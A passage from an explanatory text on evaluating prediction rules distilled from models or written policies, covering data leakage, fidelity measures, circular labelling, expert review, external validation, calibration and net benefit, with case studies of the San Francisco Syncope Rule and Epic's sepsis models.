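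The hardest leak to rule out comes from the language model's training text, which may have included a public dataset or information about the people in it. In that case, the held-out cases are not new to the model. Chen and colleagues tested for this by asking models to name the founders behind 300 profiles of successful founders. Before they anonymised the profiles, a model with web search identified 77.0% and a model without it 17.2%. After they removed names, places and dates and grouped job lengths into ranges, the figures fell to 15.1% and 1.3%. They also dropped founders whom the models had identified at least twice.

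CLIPPER's results give some idea of how much a rule writer gains from prior knowledge. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of variables and categories with meaningless codes, CLIPPER's average error with 250 training cases rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. The difference could come from background knowledge, such as how education relates to income, which would also help with new cases, or from remembering a famous dataset, which would not. Testing on data that was unpublished when the model was trained is a better check. On one such text dataset, CLIPPER still did best, with an error of 6.9% against 8.4% for its conventional counterpart.

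PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging the risk of bias in studies of prediction models, covers several of these routes. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, reviewers check whether each predictor would be available at the time of use, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether the analysis guards against leakage and overfitting.

### What careful derivation still leaves open

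Internal validation measures the average performance of a procedure for building rules, but only one rule goes into use. AgentScore's 0.71 is the average of 40 checklists, one for each fold of each task, and the checklist a hospital uses may do better or worse. A language model can also produce a different rule from the same data on another run. Kumar and colleagues did not fix the model's random seed, so repeating a CLIPPER run may produce different code. A developer therefore has to freeze one rule and test that rule.

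The outcome in the derivation data may also be a poor guide to action. Five of AgentScore's eight tasks predict what hospitals did. Four predict how long patients stayed, and one predicts whether physicians started vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A checklist can predict vasopressor treatment very well by learning which patients physicians usually treat, whether or not the drug helped them. Even a perfect AUROC would show only that the checklist matched past practice. When a physician sees the prediction, it serves as a reminder of common practice, but software that ordered the drug whenever the checklist reached its cut-off would repeat past practice, including its mistakes.

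## Agreement tests: whether the rule matches the model or text it came from

Developers can measure a distilled rule's fidelity by comparing it directly with the model. They don't need to know what happened to the patients or founders, because they can run the model on any case they make up. They can check a rule written from a policy document against the document in much the same way. Both checks can catch copying mistakes, but not mistakes in the model or the document.

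### Measures of fidelity

Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a trained neural network. They reported that the trees were comprehensible and accurate and stayed close to their networks. These are separate properties, and Andrews, Diederich and Tickle treated them separately in a survey published the same year. *Understanding the data* gives the criteria as accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency.

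The plainest measure of fidelity is the agreement rate, which misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a model flags 50 of 1,000 payments as fraud. A rule that never flags anything agrees with the model on 950 payments, or 95%. So does a rule that flags 50 payments, 25 of which the model also flagged. Cohen's kappa tells these rules apart by discounting the agreement that chance would produce:

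κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement depends on how often the model and the rule each flag a case. For the rule that never flags, it is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 95%, so kappa is 0. For the other rule, it is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%, and kappa is 0.47. When the outputs are probabilities or amounts, researchers usually report a correlation or R². An R² of 1 means the rule matches the model's outputs exactly, and 0 means it comes no closer to them than always giving the model's average output would.

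*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these measures. It examined models that take in a table of labelled cases and predict labels for new rows without further training. A simple rule counted as a faithful description of a model if its probabilities correlated with the model's at 0.85 or more, its accuracy was within three points of the model's, and kappa was at least 0.8. The model's predictions also had to survive when the researchers preserved only the components that the rule describes. One rule, a weighted vote among the labelled cases, met all these conditions for the model TabPFNv2 on 40 of 49 datasets. The same kind of rule correlated at 0.89 with another model, Mitra, but was 4.5 points less accurate, so it would have passed on correlation alone.

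The condition about components is there because two procedures can give the same answers for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The median r² between two models' confidence in the answer was 0.72, but it fell to 0.45 for the changes in their confidence when one sentence was deleted from the passage. Even the 0.72 partly reflects both models getting the easy questions right. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the r² was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 when the questions were split into two groups by correct answer. A distilled rule that relies on different inputs from its source model could likewise match it in testing and diverge once those inputs change.

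### Why fidelity is not accuracy

If a model is right in 85% of yes-or-no cases and a rule agrees with it in 95%, exactly one of them is right in each of the remaining 5%. The rule's accuracy is 80% if the model is right in all of those cases, and 90% if the rule is. If the disagreements are independent of the model's errors, the rule is right in 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5% of cases. Fidelity, the rate at which the rule agrees with the model, therefore limits how far the rule's accuracy can be from the model's, but it doesn't determine which is more accurate.

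Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula matched those predictions with an R² of 0.92, but its R² on the actual costs was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78, so fitting to the network's predictions instead made the formula less accurate.

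Some detail of the fitting probably exaggerated the gap. If Eshbaugh had fitted and scored all the formulas on the same people, adding a linear correction to the network would raise its R² by the difference between the two formulas' R², from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe for medical bills. A gap in this direction is expected, because no linear formula can beat the directly fitted one on the data used to fit it.

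Eshbaugh's other real dataset was California house prices. He trained the network on homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution and also tested it on the rest. The errors below are root mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Homes | Fidelity of the linear copy (R²) | Network's error | Copy's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
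| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Fidelity was far lower among the lowest-income homes than in the middle group, yet the copy's error was closer to the network's. Among the highest-income homes, fidelity was as good as in the middle group, but the copy did better than the network, whose predictions were much worse there. Nobody could have predicted either result from the fidelity scores alone.

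Fidelity scores for rules taken from AI judges vary even more. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) studies two language models, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, that label text as harmful or harmless. The paper's method, GloVE, collects the reasons for and against each label and condenses them into rules. For example, a request for help cutting the heads off fish is labeled "harmful" because of the cutting and despite the culinary context. Across seven datasets and both judges, the rules agreed with the judge on 57% to 98% of texts.

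The highest agreement scores are the least informative. GloVE reached 97% and 98% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, but a rule that labelled everything harmful would also agree with any good judge there almost every time. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, the scores were 74% for Granite Guardian and 60% for LlamaGuard. The lowest score was 57%, for LlamaGuard on a set of moderation examples from OpenAI, where the rules were six points more accurate than the judge they were supposed to copy.

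### Rules that do better than their source model

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, found the same thing more systematically. Their software keeps a population of rule sets, changes and recombines them at random, and favours those that agree most often with a neural network's predictions. It uses the real outcomes to train the network but not to search for rules. On each of three public datasets, covering breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, the researchers trained the network on patients with mid-range measurements and set aside those with extreme values as unfamiliar cases. They tried three cutoffs for extreme values, which gives nine comparisons. The table averages the published accuracies over all nine.

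| Method | Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 86.4% | 77.5% |
| Rules matched to the network | 84.4% | 82.5% |
| Rules matched to the real outcomes | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| Rules matched to the network on made-up patients | 80.6% | 80.2% |

The rules were less accurate than the network in eight of the nine comparisons on familiar patients and more accurate in seven of the nine on unfamiliar ones. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network smooths out noise in the outcomes, while rules are too simple to reproduce the network's quirks. Rules matched to the network had a small advantage over rules matched to the outcomes, which fits this explanation.

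An accurate rule can therefore have poor fidelity. In the heart disease data, among the 5% of patients with the most extreme values, the rules were right 85.7% of the time and the network 71.9%. They must have disagreed on at least 13.8% of those patients, and a developer who demanded closer agreement would have ended up with a less accurate rule. These patients still come from the same datasets, so the result is weak evidence of how the rules would perform in another hospital.

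The last row of the table shows the drawback of unlimited queries. To imitate a situation in which the original data are gone, the researchers drew each measurement at random from its range and had the network label the resulting patients. Many of these combinations would never occur in a real person, so the network's labels for them were unreliable. The rules copied those labels and scored almost four points lower on familiar patients. A fidelity score is more useful if the developer measures it on the kind of cases the rule will handle.

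### Test labels written by the source model

Developers without outcome records often have a language model label the test cases. If that model is also the source of the rule, the reported "accuracy" is fidelity, the rate at which the rule agrees with the model. When the model is wrong in 15% of cases, for example, a rule that copies all its answers, including the mistakes, scores 100%, while a rule that is always right scores 85%.

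This circularity can be hard to notice. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a study of automated evaluation, warns that it can arise by accident when the system under test and its evaluator share an underlying model or a similar prompt. Adding a person to the process doesn't necessarily remove it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label themes in excerpts from community conversations, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some participants worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

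The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity with equal weight. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also led people to find the theme "basing decisions on data" more often, in 19 of the 200 excerpts compared with four for people working alone. These were paid online workers on a subjective task. Specialists might resist the suggestions better, but the experiment did not test that.

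Using a different model for the labels removes only part of the problem. Schroeder and colleagues also had Llama label the excerpts. Llama's F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against those of the people working alone, so the two models applied the themes in similar ways that differed from people's. A rule distilled from GPT-4 would therefore score too high against Llama's labels.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a more careful arrangement for a small model that scores whether an AI system's reasoning is faithful. One version of Claude labelled the training data and a later version did the evaluation. Both versions come from the same company, so the comparison with people is better evidence. On 100 samples, the small model agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.82, higher than either version of Claude. Even a hundred cases labelled by people who have not seen the model's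 answers let a developer check its agreement with human judgment, which thousands of model-written labels cannot do.

### Rules taken from written policies

For rules that come from a document, it helps to distinguish verification, which checks whether a rule follows its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is right for the world. For the Ottawa ankle rule, verification would check that a program orders an X-ray whenever the checklist calls for one, and validation would check whether the checklist catches fractures. A fidelity test is verification with the source model as the specification.

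Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions*, built a pricing system for a state-owned tourism company with over a thousand pricing policies. A language model turns each policy into a tree of conditions, in which every path ends in exactly one price. When an order arrives, a language model picks the path that fits it, and ordinary code does the arithmetic. Before publication, each tree has to pass six automatic checks:

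- All required fields are present and the tree is well formed.
- Neighbouring prices use compatible units, such as per person or per group.
- Prices are plausible and not negative.
- No rules contradict each other for the same customers and dates.
- Every service named in the tree exists in the company's catalogue.
- Conditions follow the permitted format.

An operator has to correct any tree that fails a check, but none of the six checks compares the tree with the policy text. A tree could pass them all and still give children the adult price or turn "20 or more people" into "more than 20". Only the operator who reviews the tree can catch such an error, and the time to add a policy fell from about twenty minutes to about one.

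In 2,598 priced items from the second half of 2025, the system made no arithmetic errors, and its unit price matched the company's records in 85.2% of cases. Zhang and colleagues trace the mismatches mainly to garbled text from screenshots and to discounts that depend on evidence missing from the order, such as a military ID. Without that evidence, the price can be wrong even when the tree matches the policy exactly.

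The 85.2% also comes from only the easiest orders, 1,349 of the 3,842 screenshot orders. Zhang and colleagues left out the 48% in which staff had to change the list of items, another 3% in which they had to change the choice of bundle, and orders in which staff switched to another policy or the dates and group size did not match the records. The system works because three employees handle its mistakes, and the figures would not justify letting it charge customers unattended.

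In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) used a language model to turn Wikipedia's policy on neutral wording into 119 rules, then compared the rules with the policy. They checked whether each rule could be traced to a passage, whether each instructional passage had a rule, and whether the rules were distinct. All three scores exceeded 0.94. They also had two language models rewrite sentences that editors had flagged. Given the rules that applied, the models fixed 68.2% and 64.5% of the violations, compared with 32.7% and 6.5% with no rules.

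The rules clearly helped, but about a third of the violations remained. Rules from the American basketball league's labour agreement helped much less, raising the better model's share of fully correct verdicts on proposed transactions from 42.9% to 44.2%. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to cases where several rules interact. Checking each rule against its passage cannot show whether a program will combine the rules correctly.

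### Expert review of a readable rule

Some researchers see readability as a safeguard. Kodavanti and colleagues argue that domain experts can verify a concise rule set and edit out its biases, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. This argument has some merit. A kidney specialist who read the creatinine checklist would probably ask whether the test results came from before the injury, which cross-validation does not check. Review is also inexpensive and puts no patient at risk.

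In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find flaws in models that it could query but not look inside. They trained eight models on a large stroke trial to predict death or disability, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor that lowered the predicted risk. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed risk factors. The prompt named the three kinds of flaw to look for, so the result may not carry over to kinds that nobody has thought of.

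The reviewer also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. Of all the reported problems that could be checked, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the problems that failed were real but tiny steps in the model's predictions, but 15% of all checkable problems described something that was not found in the model.

Unexpected patterns were harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra accurately described what the models computed, and its written descriptions reproduced their outputs with a mean R² of 0.976. From the models without planted flaws, it drew 601 relationships that were not established medical knowledge. Only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of variables and all 17 of the established relationships that Liu and Yang checked. Among the relationships that first passed a test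 on the training data, 33% held. GPT-6 Astra's own estimates only weakly predicted which relationships would hold.

This suggests that reviewers are useful for spotting conflicts with existing knowledge but poor at judging what is new, which is usually the reason for distilling a rule. A physician can confirm that low lung function is a bad sign in cystic fibrosis, but not that the right cut-off is 30%, or that two points rather than three should trigger a referral.

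It is also easy to overestimate how much people learn from a readable rule. Gajcin et al. gave 18 colleagues either the GloVE rules or those of an older method and asked them to predict the AI judge's decision on ten prompts. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the other group 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the GloVE group rated its rules as more useful. The clinicians who preferred AgentScore's checklists were also judging the checklists' form rather than their accuracy.

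Length is part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra's faithful descriptions had a median of 128 terms, and Kodavanti and colleagues' rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions. Adding a reward for brevity reduced those averages to between 1.5 and 14, with little change in accuracy. But even a short rule can surprise its readers. The Ottawa ankle rule fits on a card, yet nobody could have predicted from reading it how much its specificity would vary between studies. A manager can approve a price list because the company sets its own prices, but an expert can't make a rule about fractures correct by approving it.

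## External validation: whether the rule holds on new data

External validation tests whether a rule works on cases that were not used to make it. Fidelity to a model and an expert's approval do not show this. Researchers apply the unchanged rule to cases from another time, place or kind of setting and compare its output with what happened. Rules tend to do worse in these tests than at derivation, sometimes much worse, and researchers can rarely predict the size of the drop from the derivation data.

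### Later patients, other hospitals and other settings

Temporal validation tests the rule on later cases from the same source. For example, *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) built models on children's health records from 2016 to early 2020 and tested them on records from 2021 and 2022. (Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection.) Such a test covers a few years of change in patients and practice, but all the data still come from the same hospitals. Geographic validation tests the rule in other hospitals or regions, as Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues did with AgentScore's checklists in a second hospital and in the Canadian registry. Domain validation tests it on a different kind of patient or in a different kind of setting, such as a general practice instead of a hospital.

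A model that performs well at several hospitals can still fail when the domain changes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected tests of the prediction tools sold by Epic Systems, a large American vendor of hospital record software. One tool estimates the risk that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. At three Duke hospitals in North Carolina, its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.76. Among 467 Duke patients who were receiving intravenous antibiotics at home, it was 0.51, about the same as guessing. Patel and colleagues had concerns about bias in the second study because it covered only one kind of patient, but it is the most relevant test for a clinic that treats only such patients.

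Whoever runs the test must first freeze the rule, including its items, weights, cut-offs and treatment of missing values. Moving a cut-off after seeing the new results turns the validation into a second derivation, as happened when researchers refined the Ottawa ankle rules. The software that supplies the rule's inputs is harder to freeze than the rule's own code. If a laboratory starts reporting creatinine in different units, the rule changes in practice even though its code stays the same. Where a language model judges whether each rule applies, as in RLIE, the model version must be frozen too.

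The usual minimum for an external validation is 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. Even then, if a rule identifies 90 of the 100 patients with the outcome, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 82% to 95%. The total number of patients matters much less than the number in each group. When 5% of patients have the outcome, a study needs about 2,000 patients to include 100 who have it.

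### Calibration and net benefit

A model can keep its discrimination in a new hospital but lose its calibration. Suppose it was trained at a hospital where 10% of patients had the condition and is then used at one where 5% do. It may rank the new patients just as well, so its AUROC stays the same, but only about 11% of the patients it gives a 20% risk would have the condition. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a methods guide, says that models that have been through validation often still perform poorly, and that their calibration is more likely than their discrimination to have worsened.

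To check calibration, researchers group patients by predicted risk and plot each group's prediction against the share who had the outcome. The calibration intercept shows whether predictions are too high or too low on average. The calibration slope should be 1. A lower slope, typical of an overfitted model, means that high risks are predicted too high and low risks too low. A yes-or-no checklist gives no probabilities, so researchers instead check whether the cases it flags turn out positive as often in the new place as in the old one.

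Net benefit combines accuracy with the cost of mistakes. It requires a decision threshold *p*, which is the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile. For *n* cases,

net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

The last term is the threshold expressed as odds. At a 20% threshold, the odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, so four false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding one case. At a 5% threshold, it takes 19 false alarms. Suppose we apply two made-up rules to 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition.

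| | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at *p* = 20% | Net benefit at *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 80 | 200 | 0.030 | 0.069 |
| Rule B | 60 | 60 | 0.045 | 0.057 |
| Act on everyone | 100 | 900 | −0.125 | 0.053 |
| Act on no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rule B is better when false alarms are fairly harmful, and Rule A is better when they do little harm. Rule B's net benefit of 0.045 is equivalent to finding 45 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. It is easy to forget to compare a rule with acting on everyone, which can do better than a decent rule at a low threshold.

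A yes-or-no rule has a net benefit above zero only if its positive predictive value is higher than *p*. It beats acting on everyone only if the share of patients with the condition among those it clears is lower than *p*. The rule is therefore worth using only for thresholds between those two percentages. The calculation assumes that acting helps patients who have the condition, which only an impact study can test.

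### The San Francisco Syncope Rule

Few patients who faint have anything seriously wrong with them, but emergency departments admit many of them as a precaution. The San Francisco Syncope Rule, published in 2004, is meant to identify those who can go home. It labels patients high-risk if they have any of the following: a history of heart failure, a hematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) below 30%, an abnormal electrocardiogram, shortness of breath, or a systolic blood pressure below 90. The researchers derived it from 684 visits to one teaching hospital, 79 of which ended in a serious outcome such as death, a heart attack or a dangerous heart rhythm.

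| Study | Patients or visits | Serious outcomes | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation, 2004 | 684 | 79 | 96% (92–100%) | 62% |
| Same institution, 2006 | 791 | 53 | 98% (89–100%) | 56% |
| Los Angeles, 2007 | 477 | 56 | 89% (81–97%) | 42% |
| Independent university hospital, 2008 | 713 | 61 | 74% (61–84%) | 57% |

The first validation, *Prospective validation of the San Francisco Syncope Rule* (2006), called the rule a valuable tool. It was a temporal validation, and the two studies done elsewhere had less favourable results. In *External Validation of the San Francisco Syncope Rule* (2007), Sun, Mangione and colleagues planned for about 50 serious outcomes, which would give a confidence interval ten points wide at the 98% sensitivity they expected. Sensitivity was 89%, with an interval 16 points wide that overlapped with the original result. *Failure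 to validate the San Francisco Syncope Rule* (2008) gives clearer evidence against the rule, which missed 16 of 61 serious outcomes. None of the four studies had 100 serious outcomes.

Sun and colleagues also compared the rule with the physicians on duty, who had admitted every patient with a serious outcome. Sending home everyone the rule cleared would have cut admissions by 12%, but five of the patients it cleared had a serious event. Physicians diagnosed 40 of the 56 events during the first visit, so predicting those was of little use. For the 16 events found later, the rule's sensitivity was only 69%.

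*Risk stratification of adult emergency department syncope patients* attributes this kind of failure to how the rules were derived. All the earlier syncope studies included patients whose serious condition was evident in the emergency department, which biases a rule towards obvious cases. This can be only part of the explanation, because the 2006 study counted only outcomes that had not been identified during the visit, and the rule still caught 98% of them.

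The rule's wording probably did as much harm, because every syncope study has defined "abnormal ECG" differently. The rule's developers later explained that the item covers any available ECG and any heart monitoring in the department, not just the first tracing. Counting the monitor readings would have raised the rule's sensitivity from 90% to 96% in one later group of patients.

The history item has a similar weakness. *A Narrative Review of Syncope Decision Rules* (2026) points out that people without health insurance may have undiagnosed heart disease. Software would probably treat the missing diagnosis as meaning that the patient has no heart disease.

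Across twelve studies with 5,316 patients, the rule's pooled sensitivity was 87%, with a confidence interval of 79% to 93% for the average hospital. For a department considering the rule, the prediction interval is more relevant because it estimates where the next hospital's result will fall. It runs from 55% to 98%.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's sepsis model is a well-known recent example of failed external validation. Released in 2018, this regression model automatically gives every hospital patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a cut-off. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, but University of Michigan researchers later found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The counts below come from the Michigan results at a cut-off of 6.

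| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value 12%. Among patients without an alert, 5.4% had sepsis, so the alerts have a higher net benefit than checking every patient or checking none only for thresholds between 5.4% and 12.1%. This means they help a hospital that would accept between 7 and 17 false alarms for each case found. A hospital that would accept fewer would do better to ignore the alerts, and one that would accept more would do better to check every patient.

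Even this overstates the model's usefulness, because staff had already started treating many of the patients it flagged. Only 183 of the 843 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

Epic and the Michigan researchers measured accuracy differently, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.63 does not mean that Epic miscalculated. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis". Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and discarded scores from after treatment had begun. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found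 that the accuracy of a locally trained model, and how much warning it gave, also varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

Timing made an even larger difference in a second Michigan study, of 77,000 patients. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when scores from the whole stay were counted. Patel and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.62 for the same patients. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise after a physician had already suspected sepsis. A vendor can truthfully report the higher figure, but a hospital that uses the model for early warning won't get that accuracy.

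Results elsewhere were no better. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a test on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model was less accurate at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Patel and colleagues obtained AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for these hospitals, with the two lowest at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston, where the alerts had a sensitivity of 14.7% within a six-hour window and a median warning time of zero minutes.

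Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's tools, covering 2.3 million patients, and pooled the results for the five tools that had more than one study. The pooled results show that the sepsis model was not the only one to perform worse than Epic had reported.

| Epic tool | Outside studies | Epic's AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 7 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, first version | 3 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
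| Readmission within 30 days | 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration tool's reported performance held up, so a vendor's figure is not always too high. The pooled sepsis figure also draws on less varied evidence than its 922,754 patients suggest, because all eleven of its results come from Michigan or the nine-hospital study. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that the review mostly covers first-generation models, that the current sepsis model can be adapted to each site, and that it advises customers to validate locally.

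### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released the new model in 2022, and by August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using scores it produced in live operation. They compared the sites at whichever cut-off gave a sensitivity of 60%.

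| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model performed better than the old one at every site. In the same patients, the old model's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and its positive predictive value was between 7% and 14%. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, the new model's AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03.

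The cut-offs in the table are more worrying for anyone who wants to automate a rule. Emory's cut-off of 37 would have missed far more than 40% of cases at Michigan. Wong and colleagues also chose the cut-offs using the same patients on whom they measured performance, so the table doesn't show how a cut-off fixed in advance would have performed.

The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

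All four sites had also tuned the model to their own past patients before switching it on, so the study tested four related models rather than one fixed model. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how the untuned version performs. They also note that a patient counts as having sepsis only if somebody orders both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which makes it more likely to be counted as correct. They think this effect was small because sepsis rates did not change when the new model replaced the old one.

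*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) has since tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, where the model ran without showing its scores to staff. Its AUROC was 0.86 when measured per patient, similar to the results at the four health systems. Measured per prediction, it was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

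The per-patient method takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it, and the highest score of the stay for everyone else. Clinicians can't know in advance which eight hours those will be. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the common practice of muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later, useful alerts. Wong and colleagues had found better per-prediction figures, between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Local tuning may explain part of the difference, although the two teams also calculated their figures differently.

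Other sepsis models have given mixed results. In *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), a children's model did worse at two emergency departments than its vendor had reported. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that Sepsis Watch's AUROC stayed between 0.91 and 0.96 at four sites of a community health system. But its area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was between 0.18 and 0.25, so most of its alerts could still be false alarms.

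### How often researchers test on new hospitals

Sepsis alerts are tested on outside data more often than most models because so many hospitals use them. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 (14.7%) tested the model on data from a hospital that had not supplied data for building it. That share rose from 2 of 28 studies (7%) in 2018 to 32 of 134 (24%) a few years later.

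The AUROC fell by 0.037 on average in the new hospitals. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies, and by 0.391 in the worst case. In 5.5% of the studies it rose by more than 0.05, which Rockenschaub and colleagues take as a sign that the two groups of patients were not comparable. A model can look better than it is at a hospital whose patients are easier to tell apart.

A model can lose its usefulness even when its AUROC falls only slightly, so an average loss of 0.037 may understate the damage. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 contest in which teams built models to predict sepsis. At a new hospital the AUROCs fell only mildly, but on the contest's usefulness score for timely predictions, the models did worse than making no predictions at all. The true average loss in AUROC may also be larger than 0.037, since researchers who plan an outside test may build models that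 generalize better.

External validation data are seldom very different from the data used to develop a model. Two public American datasets, MIMIC and eICU, appear in 70 of the 84 validated studies, and 36 used no other data. MIMIC comes from a single hospital, so much of the field has tested how well its models suit that hospital's patients. Language models may also have been trained on these datasets, so testing a rule written by a language model on MIMIC provides weaker evidence than testing a regression fitted on other data.

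### Broad validation or repeated local tests

Researchers agree that performance varies between hospitals but disagree about how to respond. Rockenschaub and colleagues argue that external validation should become standard, and that a model should be judged by its accuracy across the hospitals that might use it, unless it is meant only for the hospital that built it. Testing on existing records is enough to find many weaknesses before the model affects any patients.

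Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that no model can be validated once and for all. Patients differ between places, as do the ways staff measure things, and both change over time. A good result therefore describes one place in one period. They still want more validation studies, to measure how much performance varies and to keep models up to date. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* similarly criticizes the word "validated", because readers may wrongly take it as approval for clinical use.

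Some researchers would go further and replace external validation with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests the model on its own recent patients before using it and again at regular intervals. The sepsis results give this proposal considerable support. Results from Epic's three sites did not predict the result at Michigan, and results varied widely among the nine hospitals in the later test. Michigan could not have worked out which cut-off to use just from knowing that the second version worked at Emory.

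Relying on each hospital to test a rule on its own patients has practical problems. A small hospital with 2,000 admissions a year, 3.3% of them with sepsis, would see 66 cases a year and need about 18 months to collect 100. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients. If every site works alone, each one also has to discover the same flaw for itself. The first Epic model was already in hundreds of hospitals when Michigan published its results, and a broad independent test before release would probably have exposed the problem sooner.

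Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest a middle course of choosing test data to match the claim. A model meant for Germany needs testing across a range of German hospitals, and a later failure in a poorer country would not contradict that result. This is sensible for a developer, but a local test is still needed because a particular German hospital may be the one where the model performs worst. The stronger case is for doing both, with a broad test to decide whether a rule should be used widely at all and a local one to set the cut-off and catch later changes.

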